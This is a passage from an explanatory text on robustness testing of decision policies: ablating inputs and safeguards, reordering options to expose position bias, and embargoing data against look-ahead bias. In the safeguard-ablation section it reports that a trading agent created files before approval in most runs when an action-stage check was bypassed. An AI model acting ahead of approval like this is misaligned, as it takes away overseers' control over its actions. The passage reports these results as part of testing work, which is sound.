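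The result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen brittle case ranks above a randomly chosen case that isn't brittle. Guessing gives 0.5. The certificates averaged 0.915, from 0.831 on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, to 0.962 on Default, a credit default dataset. The headline improvement of 0.405 is over a score based on the model's output probabilities, which was barely better than guessing. Adding up Shapley values within each group scored higher, at 0.718, and the certificates improved on that by about 0.20.

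A bank might use the score to decide which confident decisions a person should check. According to the abstract, reviewing the top 20% of cases would catch 88.9% of the brittle ones. The paper's table gives 91.4% for the same quantity, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are far above the 32% to 37% caught by scores based on confidence and output probabilities.

### How much the test resembled the score

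Cenacchi and colleagues kept the disturbances that defined brittleness separate from those that produced the score, so that the score wouldn't be tested against its own results. But the separation is incomplete, because both sets of disturbances include masking groups of inputs. If removing the credit report alone flips a decision, the certificate records $k^* = 1$, and the same decision also counts as brittle whenever the random masking happens to include the credit report. A high AUROC is therefore partly a finding about the model and partly a result of this overlap.

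A second experiment removed fields that the original records marked as missing, unknown or unavailable, instead of random ones. The AUROC was 0.812 on three datasets (Adult, Bank and HELOC) and 0.827 on all the datasets with such markers. The main experiment had averaged about 0.90 on the same three datasets, so the choice of datasets does not explain the decline. The lead over grouped Shapley values also shrank, from about 0.20 to 0.13.

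We would expect that pattern if similar masking had contributed to the main result, but also if natural gaps were simply harder to predict, and the figures cannot separate the two explanations. Even the second experiment isn't fully independent, because it filled the missing fields by the same replacement rule that the score used. A better test would use records from a real outage, with whatever values the production system inserted. The researchers say that claims about deployment need validation against incident records. For now, 0.81 to 0.83 is the more relevant estimate for a lender worried about missing fields, and it still indicates a useful ranking.

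The choice of baseline made less difference. Replacing values with the training mean, the median, a neutral zero, the most common category or a missing-value code gave AUROCs between 0.896 and 0.915. The ranking stayed useful on average, but AUROC does not measure whether the same applicants flipped each time. A lender that issues certificates for individual decisions should also compare those decisions under at least two baselines.

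### What greedy search missed

For cases with few enough groups to search every possible set, Cenacchi and colleagues compared the greedy path with that full search. They report that, across 2,048 such cases, the greedy path found the minimum number of removals needed to flip the decision in 86.9% and overestimated it in 9.2%. These shares should add up to 100%, because a greedy path can't flip the decision with fewer removals than the minimum. Cenacchi and colleagues don't explain the remaining 3.9%.

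In 2.9% of cases, removing some pair of groups flipped the decision, but the greedy path needed more than two removals. This is the same failure as in the toy policy. On larger problems, beam search flipped the decision with fewer removals than the greedy path in 6.1% of cases. These rates are low, but they are averages over datasets in which most inputs may not have close substitutes. A lender that collects two proofs of income so that one can replace the other should expect more such errors.

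The paper acknowledges that redundant groups can hide fragility and suggests merging them. If the toy lender treats income records and bank-account flow as one group, removing that group lowers the score to 35 and flips the decision. For the same policy and applicant, the greedy result is therefore three removals with separate groups and one with merged groups. Both counts are correct under their own protocols, so a count means little without the list of groups. Merging is reasonable if both inputs come through the same bank connection and would fail together. If they come from different sources, it is better to keep them separate and test removing both at once.

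The certificates also showed that an accurate model is not necessarily robust to missing data. On Credit-G, a German credit dataset, a random forest had the highest predictive accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.811, and an average margin loss of 0.479. A simple neural network had a margin loss of only 0.274, but its AUROC was 0.735. On Default, CatBoost did best on both measures. A lender choosing between models would have to measure both, and might still prefer the more accurate one if its data are rarely missing.

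The researchers don't claim that the certificate is a formal guarantee or that the altered record describes a realistic applicant. A formal guarantee would need a different design, such as a policy that decides by majority vote over many randomly ablated copies of a case.

### Removing parts of the process

A policy often has components besides its inputs and formula. These may send several questions to a model, filter the documents the model receives, or check the result before the policy acts on it. Testers can remove a component in the same way as an input, by bypassing it and running the same cases again.

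A typed decision model's answer to one question can change when the same request includes another question. For example, a lender might save time by asking in one request whether the income in a file is proven and which risk band applies. The lender may assume that neither question affects the answer to the other. Delaunay tested this assumption by asking questions both separately and together. For the smallest model, adding a related multiple-choice question changed the answer to a yes-or-no question in 11.7% of 900 cases. On one of the datasets, accuracy on the yes-or-no question was 92.0% when it was asked alone and 82.7% when both were asked together. Repeated identical requests returned identical outputs, so random variation can't explain the changes.

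The paper also gives a rate of 22.4% for a subset of 450 of these cases, which would be about 101 changed answers. The whole set had roughly 105, so only about four would come from the other 450 cases. The two runs probably differed in something besides the sample, so neither rate is a precise estimate.

The effect depended mostly on whether the questions were related. Also asking whether the text was in English changed at most 4.0% of multiple-choice answers and 1.8% of yes-or-no answers in any of the four models that Delaunay tested this way. The order of the questions mattered too, as the smallest model's yes-or-no answers changed in 22.4% of the 450 cases when the yes-or-no question came second in the request, but in 0.9% when it came first. These models process text from beginning to end, so the earlier question can influence how they process the later one.

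Larger models did not always give more consistent answers. When questions were sent together instead of separately, a model with 4 billion parameters changed at most 0.2% of its answers, while one with 27 billion changed about 17% of its yes-or-no answers. A lender that tests each question separately but sends them together in practice has therefore tested a different policy from the one it uses.

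Safeguards are components too, and removing one shows what it prevents. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes QuantHarness, a system in which language models write and test trading strategies from a written request. One of its safeguards filters out decisions the system has already rejected or replaced, so the model doesn't see them at later stages. The researchers ran 30 tasks with the filter and without it, deliberately supplying outdated decisions when the filter was off. The model used invalid information in none of the runs with the filter and in 11 of the 30 without it.

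The zero confirms that the filter worked in these runs, but it reveals little about the model, because the filter kept the invalid information away from it. The 11 shows that the model often failed to recognise outdated decisions when it had to sort them out itself. "Invalid" here refers to superseded decisions from the same run, not to future market prices, so these runs did not test whether the filter would stop a strategy from using tomorrow's data.

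In ordinary runs, where nobody had planted anything, the filter made little difference. The first version of the strategy succeeded in 25 of 30 tasks with the filter and 23 of 30 without it, a gap that could easily be chance. Someone who ran only this comparison might have removed the filter as useless, which is why a safeguard against a rare problem needs to be tested in runs where the problem occurs.

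The other stress tests on QuantHarness require similar care. Without a check on which actions the model may take at each stage, the model created a file before approval in 22 of 30 runs. With the check, it did so in none. This rate depends on the model's choices, and the test gave it an incentive to act early by imposing an artificial delay. Another safeguard ensures that the system stores the strategy a reviewer approved. Mao and colleagues planned in advance to swap the strategy in 14 of 30 runs, and without the safeguard the system stored the swapped strategy in all 14. This result doesn't estimate how often swaps would happen in practice. All of these runs used one language model and tasks from the Chinese stock market.

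In *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, Sfiris (2026) applies the same method to software that lets AI agents shop for customers. One safeguard checks whether the price or stock has changed since the system approved the purchase, just before the purchase is made. Sfiris bypassed five safeguards one at a time, and each bypass produced the predicted failure, which the complete system prevented. The test cases were invented, and the sole author is at the company that developed the design. Sfiris notes that the evidence does not establish security in real use.

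Removing safeguards one at a time can miss redundancy, as can removing inputs one at a time. In these five tests each safeguard was necessary, because nothing else caught the failure. But if bypassing a safeguard had changed nothing, that would not have shown the safeguard was useless. A second safeguard might have caught the same failure, just as bank-account flow substitutes for missing income records, and the tester would have to remove both to find out.

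## Rotation: reordering and exchanging inputs

Unlike ablation, rotation keeps all the information a policy receives and changes only how it is arranged. The toy lending formula would pass any reordering test because it adds up points, and the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. Reordering can change the decisions of policies that read their inputs as a sequence, as language models do, and of policies that pick one applicant from a list.

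### Equivalent presentations

The tester starts by defining the set of equivalent presentations, which are all the arrangements that count as the same case. The policy must choose the same applicant in every one of them, not the same place in the list. If a policy picks the second entry both before and after the tester swaps the first two, it has picked two different people, which counts as a flip. (In image recognition, rotation means turning a picture by some angle, which is a different test.)

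Four tests are common. The number of runs includes the original presentation.

| Test | Change | Runs for $k$ options |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchange two options | 2 |
| Cycle | Move the first option to the end, and repeat until every option has been first | $k$ |
| Renaming | Leave the options in place and change their labels, such as A and B | 2 or more |
| Source exchange | Replace one source with another that claims to measure the same thing | 2 |

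The effects of order and labels are easy to confuse. If a list is always labeled A, B, C from top to bottom, moving an applicant to the top also gives her the letter A. To find out which of the two matters, a tester has to change them separately.

### Four candidates in a circle

Suppose a screening model rates candidates A to D at 7.0, 6.8, 6.0 and 5.0, and adds 0.5 to whoever comes first in the list. Cycling gives these results:

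| Order shown | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | A |
| B C D A | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 5.0 | B |
| C D A B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 | A |
| D A B C | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.5 | A |
| Average | 7.125 | 6.925 | 6.125 | 5.125 | A |

A wins three times and B once. The bonus changes the winner only when B is first, because B trails A by 0.2, while C trails by 1.0. Averaging raises every candidate's score by 0.125, so A still wins.

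The flip rate for this one case depends on how the tester counts. It is 33% if the tester compares the three other rotations with the original order, because one of them disagrees. It is 50% if the tester compares all six pairs of rotations, because three pairs disagree. It is 100% if the tester counts the share of cases in which any rotation changed the decision. Published studies use different counting methods, so their rates are often not comparable.

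Cycling four candidates covers four of their $4! = 24$ possible orders. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, describes the orders it leaves out. The $k!$ orders of $k$ options divide into $(k-1)!$ cyclic classes, each consisting of the $k$ rotations of one order. One round of cycling tests a single class, out of six for four candidates and about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for 20.

Within a class, the candidates keep the same neighbours. In every rotation of A B C D, C comes directly after B unless C is first. This can hide a fault completely. Suppose the model gives no bonus for first place but adds 0.5 to whoever comes directly after D, because anyone looks better next to the weakest candidate. In the rotations of A B C D, only A follows D, so A wins all four and the test finds no flip. But in the order A C D B, B scores 7.3 and wins. B directly follows D in 6 of the 24 orders, and none of them is a rotation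 of A B C D.

A tester can vary which options are next to each other without extra runs. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, used random Latin squares, which are sets of $k$ orders in which each option takes each position exactly once. Cycling the options produces one such square, but in others the options also change neighbours.

### Stable accuracy, changing answers

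A policy's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change. Suppose a policy gets 80 of 100 cases right, and reordering its inputs makes 15 of the right answers wrong and 15 of the wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, but 30 answers have changed and only 65 are right in both orders.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* reports the same effect on a larger scale in Jev, a commercial typed decision model from TypeSafe AI. Reversing the options in 1,700 questions changed 409 of version 1.14's answers, or 24%. Of these, 113 went from right to wrong, 120 from wrong to right, and 176 from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. Across eight orders of the options, the model answered incorrectly at least once on about 28% of the questions it had initially answered correctly.

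Testers sometimes measure order bias by counting how often a model picks each position, but this can hide flips as well. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separates this measure into its parts. Suppose each option appears equally often in each position. Cases where the model sticks to one option then contribute equally to every position, and any unevenness must come from the cases that flip. If a share $F$ of cases flip, and $g$ is the distribution of positions chosen in those cases, then

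$$\text{SD}(\text{all choices}) = F \times \text{SD}(g)$$

where SD is the standard deviation across positions. A score of 0.04 could mean that 10% of cases flip with a strong preference for one position, or that 40% flip with a weak one. If half of the flipping cases favour the first of two positions and half favour the second, the score is zero however many cases flip.

### Order, labels and chance

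Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, collected 1,638,000 decisions from 12 models, one of which they also ran with its reasoning switched off. Most of the decisions were answers to three-option multiple-choice questions about social groups. One question describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part, then asks which group uses drugs. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the first two options the second time.

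The swap flipped between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model and the category of question. The highest rate came from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small general language model that the researchers prompted to answer with a letter. Von, whose design ignores the order of the options, never flipped. Jev flipped on 0.1% to 2.1%, partly because it chose the "can't tell" option on 99.5% of the ambiguous questions. A model that nearly always gives the same answer, like the policy that approves everyone, rarely flips.

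Yes-or-no questions showed a more extreme effect. The researchers asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2 for 1,508 pairs of sentences. Qwen3.5-9B gave the stereotypical sentence an average probability of 1.000 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second, because it answered "yes" to almost every question. Its average over both orders was about 0.5, which looks like neutrality. An auditor who tested only one order would have concluded that the model almost always identified the stereotype or almost never did, depending on the order.

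To check whether chance could explain the flips, Mozo Quesada and colleagues reran ten of the 13 configurations with the questions shuffled into different batches. Only 0.52% of about 1.19 million matched decisions changed. For Qwen3.5-0.8B the figure was at most 4.2%, so random variation explains little of its instability. They did not rerun Jev or two reasoning models, so chance is harder to rule out for those three. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, had flipped on up to 67% of questions in some categories.

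They also tested labels separately on five models, by swapping the letters of two options while leaving the texts in place. For the model Clef, swapping the letters changed 7.5% of choices, and swapping the options themselves changed 9.5%. For Laya, the figures were 8.7% and 28.8%. Most of Clef's apparent sensitivity to order may therefore be sensitivity to letters, whereas Laya responds mainly to position. Laya was also sensitive to what the labels meant, keeping its original choice in only 77.8% of cases when the researchers labelled the options "poor", "rich" and "unknown".

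Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite a finding that cyclic rotation changes 37.4% of answers on knowledge benchmarks while accuracy stays flat, but that figure covers only cybersecurity questions. It comes from *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), which tested Jev on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Over four rotations, Jev's answer changed at least once on 37.4% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, but on only 10.6% of the 1,273 biology questions. Accuracy varied by 0.8 percentage points on the cybersecurity questions and 1.3 on the biology ones.

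Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares also sent each question four times without changing it. The answer still varied for 9.2% of the cybersecurity questions, which leaves about 28 percentage points attributable to the order of the options. Most of this order effect came from position. Jev chose the first option for 34.8% of the cybersecurity questions, although it was correct for only 26.6%, and the preference persisted when neutral symbols replaced the letters. The test covered only four of the 24 possible orders, so the share of questions with an unstable answer could be higher.

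### Long lists, rubrics and résumés

Order can matter much more when the list is long. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave language models between 5 and 160 options and found that accuracy fell as the list grew. The models increasingly chose options near the beginning and had more trouble finding a correct answer the later it appeared. Longer prompts do not fully explain the drop in accuracy. When the researchers added irrelevant text instead of options, accuracy barely fell or rose on one set of questions, though it fell by a few points on a set of medical questions.

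Liu and colleagues tested ten typed decision models and counted the questions that each model answered correctly in every order of the options they tried. For OpenAI's Decisions API, the share of questions that met this standard was 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options, but only 44.2% with 151. Part of that decline comes from the measure, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options. The model therefore had to answer a question correctly in four orders in the first test and 151 in the second. Still, the results show that a test on a short list establishes little about a long one.

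The effect also accumulates over successive decisions. On web tasks, the most robust of the ten models kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step but 53.8% by the fifth.

A policy may contain lists of options that are easy to overlook. When a language model grades a text on a scale from 1 to 5, its instructions usually describe the five scores one after another. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, reordered these descriptions for six models. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so a model with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B preferred the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. A correction that assumes every model favours the first position would therefore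 make some models worse.

When several texts competed, reordering the score descriptions also changed which text ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. A lender that uses a language model to grade applications could have the same problem even if the model reads only one application at a time.

These orders may not all be equivalent, since Pew's reason for not shuffling rating scales applies here too. The instructions still make sense in any order because each score keeps its description, but a tester might reasonably try only the usual order and its reverse.

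Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, study models that read a job posting together with many résumés and recommend the best candidates. Résumés are too long for the model to repeat, so it has to refer to candidates by an ID. It may then favour certain IDs as well as certain positions, and Du and Liu propose a way to measure each bias. They also changed how their own model processes the list, and report better recommendations than existing methods on two real datasets. The order may still matter even if recommendations are better on average, so a recruiter would still have to shuffle the résumés and compare the results.

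### Exchanging one source for another

Reordering inputs keeps all the information, so it is usually easy to argue that the case is still the same. Exchanging one source for another needs more justification. The toy lending policy passes an exchange test when bank-account flow replaces income records, because either one earns 30 points.

Suppose the lender buys credit reports from either of two bureaus and claims that the choice of bureau doesn't affect decisions. If replacing one report with the other flips a decision, the tester should compare the two reports before concluding that the model is at fault. If they list the same debts and missed payments, the policy probably handles one format badly. But one bureau may have recorded a missed payment that the other didn't. In that case, the model may have responded sensibly to each report, but the lender was wrong to treat the sources as equivalent.

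In both situations, the applicant's loan depends on which bureau the lender happened to use. The lender would have to correct the software in one and reconsider its data in the other. The tester also has to convert the scores to a common scale before exchanging them, since a 650 from one bureau may describe the same borrower as a 700 from another. A similar problem arises when a test exchanges the name on an application, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in a 2026 audit of language models, because something else may change along with the name.

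### Repairs and what they cost

The obvious repair is to run the policy on several orders and average the results. Averaging over all $k!$ orders makes the decision independent of the order, but ten options require 3,628,800 runs. Liu and colleagues compared repairs that need less compute on one small model. The table gives their results, averaged over seven datasets. "Accuracy lost" is average accuracy minus the share of questions answered correctly in every order tried.

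| Repair | Average accuracy | Accuracy lost (points) | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1 run |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 | 2 runs |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 runs |
| Shortlist, then cycle the shortlist | 68.5% | 0.0 | 14 to 32 times the text to process |
| Encode each option separately | 60.5% | 0.0 | No extra text |
| Tree attention, with training | 67.9% | 0.0 | 1 run |
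| Tree attention, added afterwards | 66.8% | 0.0 | 1 run |

With tree attention, the model processes each option together with the question but separately from the other options. Every option starts from the same position number, so the model has no information about which came first. It compares the options only at the end, when it processes them all at once to choose an answer. Training with tree attention took about 20% longer per step. Separate encoding is also independent of order, but it processes each option without the question. This reduced accuracy on questions such as "which of these is NOT true" to 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the unmodified model.

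A firm that buys access to a model usually can't change how the model processes a list, so averaging may be its only option. Averaging over one cycle of rotations takes fewer runs than averaging over all orders, but the result can still depend on the order in which somebody first wrote the list. For example, with the model that adds 0.5 to whoever follows D, averaging over the rotations of A B C D selects A. But in the rotations of A C D B, candidate B follows D three times out of four and averages 7.175 points, while A averages 7.0.

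Zhang measured this remaining effect. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, one shuffle of the options flipped between 28% and 60% of answers, depending on the benchmark. With cyclic averaging and a correction for position preferences, a shuffle still flipped between 9% and 31%. Zhang's method, IJev, first puts the options in an order that doesn't depend on their original order, then cycles them, ranks them by the result, and repeats. It averages the results across all rounds. With 20 options and 20 rounds, this takes 400 readings of the list instead of 20, plus 20 readings of single options to set the first order.

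IJev had a flip rate of zero on all five benchmarks and all five models because it discards the original order at the start. Sorting the options alphabetically would give the same result with almost no computation. If the screening model always adds 0.5 to the first candidate, and the software sorts candidates by surname, the bonus always goes to the same person. If that person is B, the model will choose B every time, and reordering the candidates won't show why. The tester has to bypass the sorting step and repeat the test on the model alone to detect its preference for the first candidate.

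Asking about each option separately avoids comparison within a list. According to *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), giving each option its own yes-or-no question made Jev's scores independent of which other options were available, but lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points.

A policy can depend on the order of its inputs even when its model ignores order. Von never changed its choice when Mozo Quesada and colleagues swapped the options, but when they swapped the sentences in the yes-or-no test, its average probability moved by 0.152. Its design prevents the order of the options from mattering, but not the order of sentences within a question. Order can also affect the decision after the model has scored the inputs. Many sorting programs leave tied entries in their original order, so if two loan applicants have 45 points each and the lender has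 money for only one, the first on file gets the loan. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) examines the same problem in tests of recommendation systems, where listing the right answers first can change the measured result even though every score stays the same.

### Close calls

In the example with the first-place bonus, averaging removes the fault, since every candidate gets an equal share of the bonus and A has the highest rating without it. But A leads by only 0.2 points, and a firm that sees only the final answer won't know that B won one of the four rotations, so the individual results are worth storing along with the average.

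Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares found evidence that averaging over rotations can correct real errors. Averaging over four rotations raised Jev's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 63.3% to 67.1%, while averaging over four identical requests raised it by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. On the biology questions, where answers were already more stable, averaging over rotations made no clear difference. Rotating only the 40% of cybersecurity questions on which the model was least confident gave 97% of the improvement, with an average of 2.2 requests per question instead of four.

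Order effects tend to appear in close cases, where the model's confidence is low. When Jev was at least 90% confident on the cybersecurity questions, its preference for the first option disappeared. Mozo Quesada and colleagues examined 82 combinations of model and dataset, and in 79 of them the answers that flipped had lower average confidence. A firm could therefore send low-confidence cases to a person. A flip in a close case still refutes the claim that order never matters, but a lender could make and test the narrower claim that order doesn't matter when the leading applicant is ahead by a stated margin.

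A verdict that flips when two candidates swap places could mean that they are close in quality, or that the model prefers the first position strongly enough to outweigh a real difference. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) studied language models that compared two candidates in both orders and under two different prompts. With random sampling switched off, one Qwen model produced 929 clear-cut ties, and in 905 of them it chose whichever candidate came first in all four runs. Identical requests rarely gave different answers. The tester can distinguish the two explanations by repeating the swap with candidates whose quality clearly differs. If whichever candidate comes first still wins, averaging the results from both orders will not show which candidate is better.

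Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about rubrics when they compared averaging scores over ten different orders with averaging over ten runs in the usual order. Using different orders brought the scores closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for models with a strong position preference. Randomly chosen orders did about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave roughly two thirds of the improvement from ten.

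Averaging also can't produce a right answer that the model never gives. Jev changed its choice on about 40% of the legal questions in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, and on over half of those questions it didn't choose the correct answer in any of the eight orders.

### The permutation test

Statisticians reorder data to find out how large a difference chance alone could produce. Suppose a tester has eight loan applications and picks four at random to carry names from one group, while the other four carry names from a second group. The policy scores each application separately, and the four highest scores all belong to the first group. There are 70 ways to choose four applications out of eight, and only one of them gives this result. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if names have no effect, is therefore $1/70$, or about 0.014. In general,

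$$p = \frac{\text{number of assignments with a difference at least as large as the observed one}}{\text{number of possible assignments}}$$

This p-value is exact because it comes from counting, so it doesn't require a large sample or any assumption about how the scores are distributed. The calculation does assume exchangeability, which means that if names had no effect, the observed scores would have been equally likely under every assignment of names. Random assignment ensures this. If the tester had put the first group's names on the stronger applications, the same calculation would give 0.014 even for a policy that doesn't use names.

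The number of possible assignments also limits how small the p-value can be. With two applications in each group there are only six assignments, so the p-value can't fall below $1/6$, however strongly the policy favours one group. Similarly, a test that uses only the $k$ rotations of a list can't produce a p-value below $1/k$, so it needs at least 20 rotations to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

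## Embargo: withholding information by date or by access

An embargo can be any of three different tests. A lender may keep later information out of the data it uses to build and evaluate a model. It may supply a delayed version of a source at decision time, such as last month's credit report. Or it may hide an attribute, such as the applicant's sex, from the policy altogether. A policy can pass any one of these tests and fail the others, so a protocol has to specify which one it uses.

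### Purging and embargo in cross-validation

Developers often estimate a model's performance on new cases with k-fold cross-validation. They divide their data into $k$ blocks, train on all but one, test on the one left over, and repeat until every block has been the test block. The method assumes that the cases are independent. In *Cross-Validation in Finance*, a chapter of his 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, Marcos López de Prado argues that the method fails on financial data and adds to overfitting when developers use it to choose a model's settings.

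Cases close together in time often share part of their outcome. A stock's return over the 20 trading days from Monday and its return over the 20 days from Tuesday have 19 days in common. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a model can predict well even if its inputs have no predictive value, because the training data already contains most of the test outcome.

López de Prado removes two sets of cases from the training data. Purging removes every case whose outcome period overlaps that of a test case. The embargo, in his narrower sense of the word, removes more cases from a gap after the test cases' outcome periods end. Suppose a lender has its decisions from 2023 to 2025 and learns each loan's outcome 90 days after the decision. The test block contains the decisions from 1 July to 30 September 2024. The lender then proceeds as follows.

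1. Record two dates for every loan, the date of the decision and the date on which the outcome became known.
2. Purge the loans before the test period. A loan from 1 April had its outcome by 30 June and can stay. A loan from 2 April got its outcome on 1 July, when the test period opens, so all decisions from 2 April to 30 June leave the training data.
3. Purge the loans after the test period. The last test loans, from 30 September, got their outcomes on 29 December. Decisions from 1 October to 29 December leave the training data, because those borrowers were repaying at the same time as the test borrowers.
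4. Add the gap. López de Prado suggests about 1% of the length of the dataset, which is 11 days here, so decisions from 30 December to 9 January 2025 leave as well.
5. Train on the remaining loans and test on the block.

Under Li's condition for late outcomes, $s + H \leq t$, the loan from 2 April would stay, because 90 days later is exactly 1 July. But the lender would need the outcome before its first decision that morning, and a record with only a date can't show whether the outcome was available by then.

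The gap after the test period is necessary because inputs can overlap even when outcomes don't. The bank-account flow on an application from early January may cover the previous three months, when the last test borrowers were still repaying. If a large employer closed in November, the January applications would reflect it, and a model trained on them might learn to give that employer's staff lower scores. It would then do well on the September loans by using information that nobody had in September. An 11-day gap is therefore too short for a lender whose inputs cover the previous 90 days, and the gap should last until 29 March 2025. The lender doesn't need a similar gap before the test period, since anyone deciding in July could have used what had happened by then.

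Even with these removals, cross-validation trains on loans made after the test period, so it doesn't show what the lender could have done in July 2024. A walk-forward test does, because it trains only on the past, and it needs no gap after the test period. López de Prado objects that a walk-forward test uses only one sequence of events, which developers can easily overfit. His alternative divides the data into blocks and holds out several at once. Holding out two of six blocks at a time gives 15 possible splits, whose test results combine into five complete histories. These give a better idea of how much the result varies, but a claim about what the policy would have decided on a particular date still requires a walk-forward test.

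These tests depend on dating each item by when the lender received it, rather than by the date printed on it. If a credit bureau corrected a March payment record in May, the tester has to replay the March decision with the uncorrected record, which is impossible if the lender overwrote it.

### What a later test period leaves open

Developers can also carry information from the test period into the policy. If a team tries 50 versions on the same test quarter and keeps the best, that quarter has influenced the policy even though none of its records entered the training data. The CFA Institute cites a finding by McLean and Pontiff that returns from signals meant to predict stock prices fell by 26% outside the original sample and by 58% after publication. This kind of selection could explain part of the 26% fall. The larger fall after publication may also reflect other investors trading on the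 same signals.

A policy that does well on a later period may still fail in use, because introducing it can change how people behave. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, studied rules that set a minimum price in auctions for advertising space. When they replayed recorded auctions under a new rule, revenue per opportunity rose by 47.7%, and by 43.9% on a later period. They still recommended a live trial instead of a launch. The replay kept every bid unchanged, but real advertisers might bid differently or run out of budget sooner if minimum prices were higher.

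A lender's records contain repayments only for loans that the old policy approved, so no choice of test period will show whether the applicants that policy refused would have repaid.

### Language models that have read about the period

Removing later cases works when the lender trains the model itself. A language model, however, has already been trained on text up to some cutoff date, which may be years after the decisions the tester wants to replay. If a tester asks such a model to judge a loan to a travel agency as of February 2020, the file may contain nothing later than February, but the model's training text described the pandemic, and deleting entries from the file cannot remove that knowledge. This advantage is called look-ahead bias.

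A tester can look for a model's memory of past outcomes by comparing models with different training cutoffs. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) checks whether the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o diverges in the period after GPT-3.5's training data ended. The study also builds a benchmark portfolio only from what the model recalls about past currency returns. Forecasts that only repeat the model's memory should add nothing to that portfolio.

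*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) instead compares cases that one model remembers well with cases it remembers badly. In simplified form, the test fits the equation

$$y = a + b\,s + c\,m + d\,(s \times m)$$

where $y$ is the actual outcome, $s$ the model's forecast and $m$ an estimate of how much the model already knows about the case. If $d$ is positive, the forecast is more informative where the model remembers more, which suggests that it draws on memory. For forecasts of companies' capital spending, an increase of one standard deviation in $m$ strengthened the effect of the forecast by about 12%. This result was only just statistically significant, with a t-statistic of 2.01.

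The study applied the test to two forecasting tasks. In both, the effect disappeared for cases after the model's training cutoff, as expected if memory was the cause. But one of the post-cutoff samples covered only 2024, and a short sample makes any effect harder to detect. The test is also one-sided, so failing to find a positive $d$ doesn't prove that the forecasts are free of look-ahead bias.

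The most direct remedy is to train a model only on text from before the decision. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of text up to a set year. The researchers checked the cutoffs by measuring perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. For the model whose data ended in 2020, perplexity rose steadily on later text.

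Dated models also make it possible to measure how much later knowledge helps. The researchers let each model score company headlines from the year after its cutoff, then scored all the headlines again with the 2024 model, and fitted

$$\text{next return} = u + v + g\,s_0 + h\,(s_1 - s_0) + \text{error}$$

where $s_0$ is the score from the model without later knowledge and $s_1$ the score from the 2024 model. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for lasting differences between companies and between dates. A positive $h$ means that whatever the 2024 model adds helps to predict returns. The paper reports that look-ahead did inflate performance. The 2024 model might have been better simply because its training text was better, but the researchers consider this unlikely, partly because another family of dated models performed steadily after 2014.

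A lender can seldom use this remedy, because the policy it wants to test usually runs on a commercial model. If the lender replaces that model with one trained only on data from before a set date, it is testing a different policy.

### What masking recovers and what it destroys

Masking leaves the model unchanged and removes details it might use to recognise a case. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), the software replaces every company name and stock symbol with a numbered placeholder before the model makes a trading decision. The prompt still includes the date and a summary of recent prices. With the date "March 2020", a model can recall that markets crashed without the company's name, and an unusual price history might identify the company. The researchers also tested an instruction to use only the data provided. This is weaker than an embargo because the model still has the information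 and may not follow the instruction.

Masking doesn't always lower measured performance. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate news headlines as good or bad for a company, and traded on the ratings. Removing company names improved returns for the period covered by the model's training data. They conclude that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its reading of the headline, which they call a distraction effect, and that this reduced returns more than look-ahead bias raised them. Masking also seemed to help after the training period, though the evidence was borderline significant. GPT-3.5 made poor use of what it remembered, and in a newer model that recalls more, look-ahead bias might outweigh distraction.

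A name can also supply context that the model should use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that the same announcement may signal deepening trouble at a retailer near bankruptcy but disciplined cost management at a profitable technology company. To isolate the effect of losing this context, the study masks transcripts of conference calls held after the models' training cutoff. The models can't have read about what happened next, so removing look-ahead bias can't explain a change in performance.

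A tester can separate the effects by running the same policy with and without names, on cases from before and after the cutoff. These invented figures give the share of correct predictions:

| Cases | Names shown | Names masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| After the cutoff | 63% | 58% | 5 points |

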